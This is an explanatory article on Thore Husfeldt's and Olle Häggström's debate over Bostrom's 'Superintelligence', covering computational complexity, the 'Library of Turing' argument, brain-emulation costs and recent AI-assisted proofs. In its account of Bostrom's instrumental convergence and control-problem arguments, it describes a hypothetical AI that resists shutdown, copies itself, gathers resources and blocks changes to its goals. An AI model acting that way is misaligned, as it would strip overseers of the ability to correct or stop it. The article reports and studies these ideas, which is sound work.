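# Thore Husfeldt and Olle Häggström on existential risk from AI

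## Who are Husfeldt and Häggström, and what question do they share?

Thore Husfeldt is a theoretical computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen, and Olle Häggström is a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Both have written about superintelligence, a hypothetical agent much smarter than the best human minds in practically every kind of thinking. They ask whether it poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently crippling humanity's potential. In *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* (2015), Husfeldt argued that a superintelligent program probably exists in principle but that nobody may ever find it. Häggström answered on his blog, and in 2017 Husfeldt spoke at a workshop on existential risk that Häggström had helped to organise in Gothenburg. Both had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) closely,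 and their disagreement starts from that book.

### Two careers

Husfeldt designs algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that programs carry out, and studies how much work they need. Over twenty years he has repeatedly returned to graph colouring, the task of colouring a network of points with as few colours as possible so that no two linked points match. (Drawing up an exam timetable is the same task: the exams are points, a link joins two exams that share a student, and the colours are time slots.) With a standard method, the work roughly triples with every point added. On his news page Husfeldt described how researchers spent decades reducing that factor from 3 to 2.4423, 2.4151, 2.4023 and 2.3236, until he, Andreas Björklund and Mikko Koivisto got it to 2. For a network of fifty points, going from 3 to 2 cuts the work by a factor of about 640 million. The work still doubles with each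 new point, though, and someone who has worked to reduce such a factor by hundredths will look closely at any plan that puts off dealing with growth.

Husfeldt took a permanent post in Copenhagen in June 2008 and kept his position in Lund, where students had given him two teaching prizes the year before. He became a professor in Copenhagen on 1 October 2019, and was also a professor at Lund at the time, according to the IT University of Copenhagen's *Newly appointed professor makes hard explanations easy* (2019). The page *Thore Husfeldt* in the publication database csauthors lists both affiliations and papers up to 2025. He was one of four researchers behind Basic Algorithms Research Copenhagen (BARC), which began with a grant of nearly 40 million Danish kroner, as Arildsen reported in *Copenhagen launches international powerhouse for algorithm research* (2017). BARC still listed him as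 a core researcher in October 2026.

Häggström came to the subject from a more distant field. He took his doctorate in 1994 and became a full professor in 2000, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Olle Häggström*. The publication list on Chalmers' *Olle Häggström* has 164 items, most of them in probability theory. Many concern percolation, the study of questions such as whether water poured on a stone with randomly placed pores will get through. One of his books, *Finite Markov Chains and Algorithmic Applications*, also deals with algorithms.

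Häggström changed direction in mid-career. He writes on his profile page that proving obscure theorems had been fun but no longer motivated him enough, and that he set out to work on the most crucial issues facing humanity. An early result was *Here Be Dragons* (2016), a book about a range of technologies that could transform human life, including AI. The philosopher Lars Bergström reviewed it in the Swedish journal *Filosofisk tidskrift* and took its main message to be a call for much more research of the kind then under way in Oxford and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Häggström recalls that AI still seemed somewhat abstract to him at that time, because he thought the great transition was most likely decades away.

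Since 2011 he has also kept a blog, *Häggström hävdar* ("Häggström claims"), mostly in Swedish, where he answered Husfeldt. He still posts there, but in November 2025 he started a second blog, in English, about AI risk. He also still has the same post at Chalmers. *Politiken möter vetenskapen* (2026), Chalmers' notice for a public conversation with a member of parliament, lists him as a professor of mathematical statistics and a member of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences.

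Häggström has a theory about why people in Husfeldt's field, computer science, tend to be less worried than he is. A journalist had asked him why the three highest estimates of AI catastrophe in a newspaper survey all came from Chalmers mathematicians. In *Tre svar på frågan om matematiker är mer benägna än andra att...*, Häggström (2026) pointed to the "AI winters" of 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, when funding dried up after researchers had promised too much. He thinks computer science departments came out of them with a taboo against talking about any AI more advanced than what already exists. He grants that his evidence is anecdotal, and he does not mention Husfeldt. The theory would fit Husfeldt badly, since he wrote an essay about AI that did not exist and gave reasons from the theory of computation for doubting that it would.

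### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher then at Oxford, begins from the possibility that machines will overtake human intelligence. He suggests that researchers might get there by simulating a particular brain in detail (whole brain emulation), improving present methods of machine learning, or raising human intelligence by genetic means. He does not need to know which of these will succeed, because his argument is mainly about what happens afterwards. An AI that is better than people at most things is also better than people at building AI, so it can build a better one, which can build a better one still. AI might then go very quickly from human level to far above it.

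The danger comes from the machine's goal, even when that goal seems harmless. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, engineers tell a superintelligent machine to make paperclips. If that is the whole order, the machine may turn everything within reach into paperclips, including people. If they word the order more carefully, it may first convert the solar system into microprocessors to build a cleverer machine that would make paperclips better. However the engineers fix the wording, the machine can still obey the order in a way they would hate.

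Husfeldt found this part of the book persuasive and adds an example of his own. In Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the apprentice orders an enchanted broom to fill a bathtub, and the broom keeps fetching water long after the tub is full. Husfeldt suggests that a superintelligent broom would probably have killed the apprentice and thrown the body into the tub, since a body is about 70 per cent water. He adds that programmers and lawmakers know well that if an instruction can be misunderstood, someone or something will misunderstand it.

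Two general claims support the paperclip story. According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have almost any ultimate goal, so great intelligence doesn't guarantee decent aims. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, almost any ultimate goal gives an AI reason to pursue the same few intermediate goals. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can't make them if someone switches it off, so it has reason to prevent that. It has similar reasons to gather resources, copy itself to other computers and keep anyone from changing its goal.

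Bostrom calls the task of making a superintelligence act as its makers want the "control problem". He thinks people have to solve it before the machine becomes superintelligent, because afterwards the machine would resist correction. The problem is partly technical and partly philosophical. For example, a machine told to make people happy may rewire their brains so that they are happy whatever happens to them. The problem is also political, because if companies or armies are racing each other, none of them wants to be the one that stops. That makes "pull the plug" poor advice even when the machine can be switched off.

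Bostrom hedges nearly all of this. He wrote in the preface that the book was likely to be "seriously wrong and misleading", but that he thought the alternatives were worse, including the view that we can safely ignore the subject for now.

### Häggström's verdict in 2014

Häggström reviewed the book for the Swedish magazine *Axess* and put an English translation on his blog that September. The review is close to an endorsement. Häggström (2014) wrote in *Superintelligence review* that if the book got the reception it deserved, it might turn out to be the most important alarm bell since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, or ever. He found it hard to say whether 2030 or 2200 was the more realistic guess for a breakthrough. In a footnote, he referred readers to the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that the transition to superintelligence would be fast, and said Hanson's argument deserved serious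 attention.

Five follow-up posts appeared within about a week. The third, *Superintelligence odds and ends III* (Häggström, 2014), is the most personal, because Häggström had been working with Claes Strannegård on projects whose eventual aim was an AI with general intelligence. He considered whether he was making things worse, and answered that the speed of AI research matters less than its ratio to the speed of work on the control problem. Very few AI researchers cared about control, and by joining them he could raise the share who did, perhaps further if he persuaded others. He allowed that he might be deluding himself. He also considered a more cunning defence, which Bostrom had borrowed from Eric Drexler: people prepare for a danger only once a large research effort is under way, so starting the research early gives them more time to prepare. Häggström disliked this defence because,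 he wrote, if everyone in a public debate says what seems strategically useful, nobody can tell any longer what anyone believes.

Häggström was also used to arguing with sceptics. In October 2013, David Sumpter called the idea of an intelligence explosion nonsense in a guest post for him, and Häggström replied the next day (both posts are listed in the index of his posts on the subject, Häggström 2014).

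Häggström's review spends very little space on whether people can build an AI beyond human intelligence. He says that theoretical arguments support the conclusion that they eventually can, then moves on to what would follow. Husfeldt specializes in algorithms, so he was likely to examine that step closely.

### Minds as programs and the price of search

People who think such a machine is possible usually rely on some form of functionalism, the view that a mind is defined by the processes it carries out, so that a faithful simulation of a brain would be a mind. Husfeldt calls this a tacit assumption of Bostrom's book. A game of chess is the same game whether it is played on a wooden board or by post, and functionalists think a mind is likewise the same whatever it runs on. Critics reply that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. That reply has some force against the claim that a simulated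 brain would feel anything, but much less against the paperclip story, which needs only a program that can plan and act at least as well as a person. If we grant that such a program is possible, questions about intelligence become questions about computation, and computer scientists like Husfeldt have a good deal to say about those.

It deals mostly with how much computation a problem requires. For example, a host might know sixty people, some of whom cannot stand each other, and want to invite as many as possible without seating two enemies at one table. Listing the quarrels is easy, since the host only has to consider each pair once. Finding the best guest list is harder. The obvious method is exhaustive search, which means trying every candidate solution, in this case every possible guest list. Each acquaintance is either on a list or off it, so each new acquaintance doubles the number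 of lists.

| Acquaintances | Pairs to consider | Possible guest lists | Time to try all lists, at a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 60 | 1,770 | about 1.2 quintillion | 36,500 years |

The number of pairs grows polynomially, which means the work rises only as a fixed power of the number of acquaintances, in this case roughly the square. The number of lists grows exponentially, so each additional acquaintance multiplies the work. Faster computers help little against exponential growth. A computer a thousand times as fast lets the host consider only about ten more acquaintances in the same time.

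The party also illustrates the classes P and NP. P is the class of problems that some method can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes answer can be proved with a solution that takes only polynomial time to check. "Can I invite twenty-five of these people without a quarrel?" belongs to NP, because a proposed guest list can be checked by looking at 300 pairs. Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same class, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. Most specialists expect that they are not.

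The host's problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A fast method for solving every case of it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and nobody knows of one. For some problems, even a rough answer is hard to find quickly. In 2004 Husfeldt, Björklund and Sanjeev Khanna showed that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method for finding the longest path through a network of one-way links can guarantee a path much longer than a single link.

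These results are about methods that must work in every case, but some cases are easy. If all the quarrels at the party involve the same uncle, the host can solve the problem by leaving him out. Real problems often have this kind of structure. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, says that good tools can now solve or approximate many practical cases of problems in this family, so a proof of hardness has become a reason to try other approaches rather than give up.

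The amount of computation that exhaustive search needs rules out that method, but leaves open whether the problem has a structure that somebody could exploit. Functionalism gives a reason to believe that a program as intelligent as a person could exist, but doesn't explain how to write it. Husfeldt and Häggström could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether anyone can find a superintelligent program, if one is possible.

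## Why did Husfeldt think a superintelligence might never be found?

Husfeldt gave his answer in a ten-page review of Bostrom's book, which he also put on his blog in English as "The Monster in the Library of Turing". He accepts far more of the book than most of its critics did. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A mind is a computation, so a program could be a mind.
2. An imaginary library holds every possible program, including one that answers questions exactly as Einstein would have.
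3. Human brains are very unlikely to be the best possible, so the library also holds a superintelligent program, which Husfeldt calls the monster.
4. Anyone who found and ran that program would probably cause a catastrophe.
5. A program can be in the library without anybody being able to find it. Trying every program is hopeless, and nobody knows a method that leads to this one.

He concludes that people may never meet the monster. His quarrel with Bostrom begins only at the last step.

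### What he grants Bostrom

Bostrom opens his book with a fable about birds who look for an owl chick to help them build nests. The chick will probably eat them when it grows up. Husfeldt prefers the comparison with the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom, unlike the owl, has no aims of its own.

Husfeldt doubts that more careful orders would help much, because people would first have to agree on what they want. They would have to decide, for example, whether a paperclip machine should make sure that no children die, whether that includes unborn children, and whether it is in an alcoholic's interest to get alcohol. Even with good answers, somebody would still have to give a vastly superior intellect a reason to obey. In a footnote he says he likes one proposal, which is to build an AI that craves cryptographic puzzles whose answers people already know. He writes that if we are designing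 a superintelligence now, we have one chance to make sure it treats us as well as we treat gorillas.

He also grants functionalism, at least for the sake of the argument. If a simulated brain is a mind, some program would reply as Einstein would have if someone asked him what 5 + 5 is or whether he liked Brahms, or requested a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then an open problem. Nobody knew what such a program would look like, but it might consist mostly of a map of the connections between Einstein's neurons. Researchers have had such a map for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since the mid-1980s. Einstein's brain is much larger, but Husfeldt does not find the principle absurd.

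From there he argues that some program must be far more intelligent than any person. Otherwise Einstein's brain would be about as intelligent as the laws of logic allow, and evolution would have built the best possible problem-solver in a few million generations. He finds that improbable and rather smug. His argument shows that a program could be smarter than Einstein but gives little indication of how much smarter, though it would be an odd coincidence if the limit were just above human intelligence.

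### The library and its models

Husfeldt took the library from "The Library of Babel", a 1941 story by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges. The library holds every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page, about 80 characters to a line and an alphabet of 25 symbols. That makes 25<sup>1,312,000</sup> books. One of them contains *Hamlet*, others contain *Hamlet* with a single misprint, and nearly all the rest are gibberish. The librarians live in despair because everything worth knowing is on the shelves and they have no way to find it.

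The American philosopher Daniel Dennett had already adapted the story for biology. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett (1995) described a Library of Mendel that holds every possible DNA sequence, most of which would not produce a living thing. He used "Vast" for numbers very much more than astronomical and "Vanishing" for correspondingly small fractions. Borges's library has Vastly many readable books, but they are a Vanishing fraction of the whole. It holds Vastly many copies of *Moby Dick* with a few misprints, almost all of them good enough to read, yet a visitor dropped into the library at random would practically never find a grammatical sentence. Similarly, there may be Vastly many superintelligent programs without even one being easy to find.

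Dennett also described a library of programs, the Library of Toshiba, which holds every string of 0s and 1s up to a megabyte long. His old Toshiba laptop runs them. He wrote that the interesting programs are Vanishingly hard to "find", which is why software companies make people rich. But he invented this library to defend AI against the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no program could have a mathematician's insight. Dennett replied that the theorem doesn't rule out programs that make mistakes and are still very good. Husfeldt credits Dennett with the Library of Mendel but doesn't mention the Library of Toshiba.

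In the Library of Turing, every volume contains code in Lisp, an early programming language for AI, and every room has a computer to run it on. Other general-purpose languages would work too, since each can simulate the others. Most volumes do nothing useful, and many crash the computer. Near the entrance is a worn volume with a program that prints "Hello, world!". Next to it is one containing "Etaoin shrdlu", which isn't a valid program. Another holds Eliza, a program from 1966 that imitates conversation by turning the user's sentences into questions. Further off are IBM's Watson and Apple's Siri. Husfeldt doesn't specify the library's size, but Häggström (2015), in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, suggested including every sequence of up to about 10<sup>20</sup> characters.

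### Why exhaustive search fails

To people outside computer science, Husfeldt writes, the rest may look fairly trivial. Computers are good at dull, repetitive work, so one of them could go through the library volume by volume and would reach the monster sooner or later. He calls this a fallacy, and uses the friendly little program near the entrance to show why:

`(print "Hello, world!")`

It has 23 characters, counting the spaces, brackets and quotation marks, and each could be any of 128. Suppose a computer examines 10<sup>9</sup> strings a second, which is generous because it allows one operation for each string and no time to run it. The universe is about 14 billion years old, or 4.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds, so a computer that started at the Big Bang would have examined about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> strings by now. It would have finished the roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> strings of length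 12, but less than a fifth of the 128<sup>13</sup>, or about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>, strings of length 13.

More computers hardly help. Each extra character multiplies the work by 128, and a million is less than 128 × 128 × 128, so a million computers get less than three characters further than one. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2001) that even all the matter in the universe can have performed at most 10<sup>120</sup> operations since the universe began.

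| Searching since the Big Bang | Strings examined | Longest length searched completely |
|---|---|---|
| One computer | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 12 characters |
| A million computers | 4 × 10<sup>32</sup> | 15 characters |
| A trillion computers | 4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 18 characters |
| The whole universe, at Lloyd's limit | 10<sup>120</sup> | 56 characters |

Lloyd's limit would leave room for "Hello, world!", but not for a program of sixty characters, and Eliza is much longer than that.

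Husfeldt expects someone to call this a banal point about quantities, since the search would still succeed in principle. He answers that the quantities are his point, and that a person can accept functionalism and still be indifferent to the prospects for AI. He complains that Bostrom pays almost no attention to such matters, and quotes Bostrom's claim that once people can automatically simulate small amounts of brain tissue, the problem "reduces to one of scaling". Husfeldt considers scaling the whole problem, but Häggström disputed this.

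### A path nobody knows how to follow

Nobody writes programs by exhaustive search. A beginner can type a "Hello, world!" program in less than a minute. In *Out of Control*, the writer Kevin Kelly observed that finding a particular book in a library of all possible books is equivalent to writing it. Husfeldt's conclusion therefore depends on what he says about methods better than blind search.

He agrees that such methods can exist, because nature has already found one monster, the human brain, through hundreds of millions of years of mutation and selection in environments that favoured cognition. So a path of small improvements does lead through the library to Einstein's brain. But he argues that people don't know how to recognise that path or follow it efficiently. In Dennett's example, a path connects *Moby Dick* to *David Copperfield*, because one can turn the first into the second by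 changing one character of text at a time. But someone partway along it would find it almost impossible to tell from the nearby books which way to go.

One way round this would be to let intelligence evolve inside a computer. Husfeldt replies in a footnote that this only moves the problem, because instead of simulating a brain, the programmers would have to simulate a whole competitive environment with all the brains in it. His complaint that Bostrom neglects computing resources is a little unfair here, because Bostrom and Carl Shulman had examined this route in a 2012 paper. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, a page on the Alignment Forum, they concluded that matching the computation behind the evolution of intelligence would take more than a century of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every two years. A century of such doubling would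 make computers about 10<sup>15</sup> times as powerful, enough to extend the exhaustive search for "Hello, world!" by seven characters.

Husfeldt writes that AI researchers in the 1960s may have thought they were on another path to superintelligence, but that if they were, they have since left it. The field had moved from symbolic reasoning, in which programmers write out rules for the machine to reason with, to statistical methods such as machine learning. He thought these methods were an unlikely path because they do not aim to build models of cognition. He gives this judgement one sentence and no further argument, although developments in the following years tested it more than any other claim in the essay.

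He puts more weight on what his own field had learned about hard problems. Many computational problems look innocent, he writes, but for many of them nobody knows anything better than exhaustive search, even after more than a generation of serious research. He calls its main conclusion bleak: "for most computational problems we don't know what to do." He was involved in this research himself. *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026), a survey of the field, cites two volumes he co-edited, from seminars on the exact difficulty of NP-hard problems and on exponential algorithms.

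A standard example is CNF-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of *n* yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a given list. Exhaustive search tries up to 2<sup>n</sup> settings. For a hundred variables, a method that needed only 2<sup>0.9n</sup> steps would be about a thousand times as fast. The strong exponential time hypothesis is a conjecture that no improvement of that kind works for conditions of every length. Cygan, Dell and colleagues (2011) proved in *On Problems as Hard as CNF-SAT* that if the conjecture holds, no such improvement exists for three other well-known problems either.

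However, they describe the field more optimistically than Husfeldt does. They write that exhaustive search is still the fastest known method for "some basic problems", but that researchers have found faster ones for numerous others, including graph colouring, Husfeldt's own speciality. These faster methods still take exponential time, so they don't refute him, but his "many" may be too strong.

It is also unclear what these results imply about the monster. Husfeldt presumes that finding a superintelligent program is probably one of the hard problems, because nobody knows how to do it. He does not prove this, and could not, because nobody has defined the problem precisely enough. Dennett's discussion of chess suggests that even a proof of hardness might not settle the matter. A program could play perfect chess by working through every possible game, but this is hopelessly slow, and most experts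 doubt that a practical method for perfect play exists. Yet the ordinary chess programs on Dennett's laptop beat him every time. A superintelligence would likewise only have to be better than people, which is a much lower standard than perfection.

### In case he is wrong

Husfeldt writes that if his view is correct, superintelligence is an entertaining fiction, and we might as well worry about overpopulation on Venus. But he also says that he is betting the future of human civilisation on an assumption about the difficulty of a problem he can't even define. He thinks his reasons are good and rest more firmly on what is known about computation than Bostrom's extrapolations do. Still, if he is wrong and Bostrom is right, humanity will soon be dead unless it invests in Bostrom's research.

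Husfeldt suggests that it might be wise to take Bostrom's worry seriously. He compares this to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that it is prudent to believe in God because a believer who is wrong loses little and an unbeliever who is wrong loses everything. He gives no probability, and the comparison has a well-known weakness. The same reasoning would justify preparing for any disaster that is bad enough, including the alien invasion he dismissed a few lines earlier.

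Husfeldt made a stronger case for research that would be worth doing even if nobody ever found a superintelligence. He listed the problem of expressing human values in a form that a machine can use. Algorithms already choose people's news, set their insurance premiums and filter their friends and potential spouses, so it matters now whether those decisions agree with human values. He also listed program verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification. Computer scientists had worked on this for decades and still found it very hard for even short programs, but Husfeldt thought their tools might help with the control problem. His third suggestion was the design of incentives, which game theorists and computer scientists study together. He was unsure whether superintelligence would become a respectable topic in any of these fields, and thought it might depend on researchers'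 social habits and on who was willing to fund the work.

The remark about money leads Husfeldt to guess at the effect Bostrom's book might have. Researchers had been presenting artificial general intelligence as the great hope of their field. If the public came to see it as a threat, he writes, it would move from the "Goals" section of a research plan to "Ethical considerations", alongside animal experiments and dangerous viruses. Researchers would then have to answer to the public for it, which would itself be a reason to study the control problem.

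Husfeldt still held this view four years later. Arildsen reported in *Skal vi frygte kunstig intelligens?* (2019) that Husfeldt imagined AI researchers might have to account for safety in their project descriptions, as researchers on infectious diseases already do. He also said funders would have to decide whether to fund or reject a project described in its application as a possible first step towards general AI.

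## Where did Häggström agree, and where did he part from Husfeldt?

Häggström replied on his blog on 16 April 2015, before the essay appeared in print. He agreed with nearly all of it, including the claim that exhaustive search is hopeless. But he thought people could search the library in much better ways, and that a superintelligent program was therefore a realistic prospect.

### A critic he took seriously

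In the post, Häggström named Selmer Bringsjord, Rodney Brooks, David Deutsch, Steven Pinker, John Searle and David Sumpter as critics he answers in *Here Be Dragons*, then forthcoming. He wrote that, unlike nearly every other critic, Husfeldt neither attacked straw men nor fell into any obvious fallacy. Husfeldt had read Bostrom carefully and accepted many of his arguments, but disagreed on at least one crucial point.

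Häggström accepted the early steps of Husfeldt's argument, from functionalism to the claim that the library contains the monster. He also agreed that nobody could find the monster by searching blindly.

Häggström also agreed that P most likely differs from NP, a conjecture Husfeldt had given in a footnote as one formal version of his claim that many innocent-looking problems are hard. But Häggström did not see why this would be "such a blow" to the prospects of finding a superintelligent program, since people do many wonderful things without solving NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

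### Structure in the library

Häggström's main objection is that the library has structure, which can make exhaustive search unnecessary. A lock with six dials, for example, has a million combinations. If it opens only when all six digits are right, and gives no sign before that, a thief may have to try them all. But if each dial gives a little when it reaches the right digit, the thief can set the dials one at a time, in at most sixty tries.

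Häggström writes that Husfeldt's argument would be complete if the Library of Turing were like the first lock. But then nobody could write useful programs, and people write them all the time. A program that almost works usually gives its author a clue about what is wrong. Programmers also reuse parts that already work, such as sorting routines, so they don't have to search for them. Husfeldt mentions this reuse in another footnote, where he imagines large programs spread over several volumes that use one another as subroutines.

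Häggström adds that evolution produced the human brain, and much else, without foresight, which he calls "very suggestive". People could imitate evolution inside a computer and improve on it by using their intelligence to make "clever macro-moves". An engineer can replace a whole component or start again from a different design, whereas evolution mostly changes a genome in small steps, and each intermediate animal has to survive.

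Häggström had met the opposite assumption before, in William Dembski's *No Free Lunch*. Dembski, who believes that an intelligent being designed living things, tried to prove in the book that Darwinian evolution is impossible. The title alludes to theorems showing that no search method does better than blind search when averaged over every possible landscape. But most possible landscapes have no more structure than random noise, so a searcher learns nothing from a creature's neighbours. Real genomes are different, since an animal with one altered letter of DNA can usually still function. Häggström accuses Dembski of hiding the assumption of a structureless landscape behind "mathematical smokescreens", but adds that Husfeldt is an honest thinker who makes no such pretence.

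That concession also limits the argument's force against Husfeldt. He had already granted that a path leads to Einstein's brain, so proving that the library has some structure does not refute him. His complaint was that nobody has labelled the shelves or drawn useful maps. Working software shows that people can find their way around the parts of the library they know, but not that a path continues beyond human intelligence or that anyone could follow it in a reasonable time. Häggström seems to have seen this, because he described the disagreement as one between their intuitions. He offered no calculation for his own, which was that there was "a good chance (or risk!)" of superintelligence before the end of the century, and perhaps a lot sooner.

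### What would it cost to simulate a brain?

Häggström found one passage in the essay a little misleading. In it, Husfeldt objects to Bostrom that scaling is the whole problem in brain emulation. Because the essay is about exponential growth, this seemed to imply that the resources needed to emulate a brain grow exponentially with its size. Häggström asked whether Husfeldt meant that. He expected them to grow in proportion to the size, or as some low power of it, because he could not see where a combinatorial explosion would come from.

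Husfeldt replied in the comments that he was claiming neither that emulation scaled exponentially nor that it was feasible. He had "cherry-picked" the most blatant passage he could find to show that Bostrom cared little about scaling, and it happened to concern brains. But he thought quadratic scaling would be bad enough, and he worked out an example.

Suppose a simulation has to consider every pair of neurons at every step. Husfeldt put the number of neurons at 10<sup>9</sup> or 10<sup>10</sup>. With the lower figure, one step takes 10<sup>18</sup> operations. He guessed that a brain might run at 100 steps a second, which makes 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Matching that would take 10<sup>11</sup>, or 100 billion, computers that each do 10<sup>9</sup> operations a second.

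Another commenter asked why anyone would consider every pair when each neuron has only about 1,000 connections. Someone else estimated that the brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> connections. If each connection takes one operation per step, the total is much smaller than Husfeldt's, even though this estimate includes a hundred times as many neurons as his.

| What the simulation considers at each step | Operations per step | Operations per second | Machines needed |
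|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of 10<sup>9</sup> neurons (Husfeldt's example) | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> | 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Every pair of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Each of 10<sup>14</sup> connections | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>7</sup> |

Husfeldt conceded that there was "no reason for quadratic time". He had only wanted to show that a problem can be out of reach without being NP-hard. That is true, but his example is weak, because whether the problem is out of reach depends so much on the assumptions and the hardware. One AI chip from the early 2020s does around 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second. Counting arithmetic alone, ten such chips would be enough for the row of the table with the fewest operations, and 100,000, about as many as a large data centre holds, would be enough for Husfeldt's. More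 computing power can keep up with quadratic growth in this way, but hardly with exponential growth.

However, the arithmetic may be the easy part of the simulation. Husfeldt warned that nobody knew how to describe what a neuron does, let alone in a single operation, and that his simulated Einstein might do no more than "drool, intellectually speaking". The simulation also needs a map of the brain. One commenter thought that finding the right configuration might require a nearly exhaustive search, and another replied that the task looked more like copying. The second commenter is right if instruments can measure the strength of every connection. If they can only show which neurons are connected, somebody has to find strengths that work, which could be very hard.

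Husfeldt also asked whether one Einstein at ten times the speed is better than ten Einsteins, and pointed out that people can already produce new brains by having children. This is a fair objection to equating emulation with superintelligence. But emulation is only one of Bostrom's routes to superintelligence, so the others would remain open even if emulation were prohibitively expensive.

### Hard problems and easy cases

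The argument about structure came up again nine years later, over machine learning. A 2024 paper had claimed to prove that nobody can feasibly produce human-level AI by learning from data. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies a flaw in the proof. The informal argument is about learning from examples of situations and the behaviour that goes with them, but the proof relies on letting those examples follow almost any pattern. Human behaviour follows some particular pattern, which may be much easier to learn than the hardest possible one. Dembski had made a similar assumption about landscapes. The reply establishes that a proof of this kind faces fundamental barriers, but not that human-level AI can be produced by learning from data.

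Training a neural network, the method behind today's leading AI systems, is itself a search through a library of programs. What the network does depends on a long list of numbers called weights, and each setting of the weights is in effect a different program. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has about 10<sup>4,800,000,000</sup> settings, while Borges's library has about 10<sup>1,834,000</sup> books. A training program tries only a tiny fraction of the settings. It measures the network's error on some examples, calculates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Finding the best possible weights is NP-hard in general, but engineers only need good ones.

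Husfeldt called nature's path to the brain a "gradient", and he thought people could not follow it. Machine learning follows a different gradient, which people can calculate. It has led much further than he expected, though nobody yet knows where it ends.

Meanwhile the theory of hard problems has become, if anything, bleaker. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explained in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies many optimisation problems are NP-hard even to approximate slightly better than a standard method does. In November Anthropic released a proof that the classes VP and VNP differ, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. This result is an algebraic analogue of the claim that P differs from NP, and Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers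 had regarded it as a warm-up for that problem since the late 1970s.

Both results support Husfeldt's view that many problems have no fast general solution, and AI found the proofs. This combination fits Häggström's 2015 position well. A system, like a person, can be extremely capable without being able to solve every case of an NP-hard problem.

### Machine learning and the Riemann hypothesis

Husfeldt's remark that machine learning was an unlikely path to AI now looks weaker than the rest of his argument. The first commenter under Häggström's post objected at the time that researchers were moving to statistical methods because they worked better. Another replied that these methods might work better and still be far from AI, which was reasonable in 2015.

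One of Husfeldt's requests to the simulated Einstein, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, happens to make a useful test. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. In *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Howlett reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, still could not prove it in August 2026, although it had made significant progress on a related problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

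The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proves the right statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. One of these checkers took only 3 minutes and 15 seconds with 64 threads running at once, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

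Mathematicians had looked for a proof for 167 years, so finding one was much harder than checking it. Finding a proof of a given length is NP-hard in general, and this one is far longer than any book in Borges's library, so no exhaustive search could have found it. Alpöge and Claude must have exploited structure, whether or not anyone can yet describe it.

This counts heavily against Husfeldt's objection that statistical methods do not aim to build models of cognition. Such methods produced Claude, which has now helped to settle what many considered the most important open problem in mathematics. The symbolic tradition contributed too, since Lean's checker applies fixed logical rules, but the checker only verified the proof, and finding it was harder.

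How much credit Claude deserves is disputed. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stressed that an exceptionally talented mathematician had guided the work for months, and argued that a true general intelligence would not have needed him. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus and Alpöge can both be right, because a system that needs an expert to steer it falls short of what Bostrom described but can still be better than that expert at much of the work.

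Other critics object that nobody has learned much from the proof. Its written explanation runs to about 250,000 pages and would take almost seven years to read at a hundred pages a day. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight. This is a serious complaint about what mathematics is for, but it offers little reassurance about AI. Bostrom's paperclip machine would be no less dangerous if people didn't understand its plans. AI proofs also need not stay opaque, since human experts have already worked through an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

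One commenter in 2015 had expected that people would always be able to follow, at least in principle. The commenter argued that no mathematical result is understandable only to clever people, because anyone can check a proof one step at a time, and inferred that a fairly short program might supply the core of all mathematical reasoning and could eventually lead to the monster. The Riemann proof fits the first idea, since every step is simple enough for a program to check. But that may be little help to a human reader when there are enough steps.

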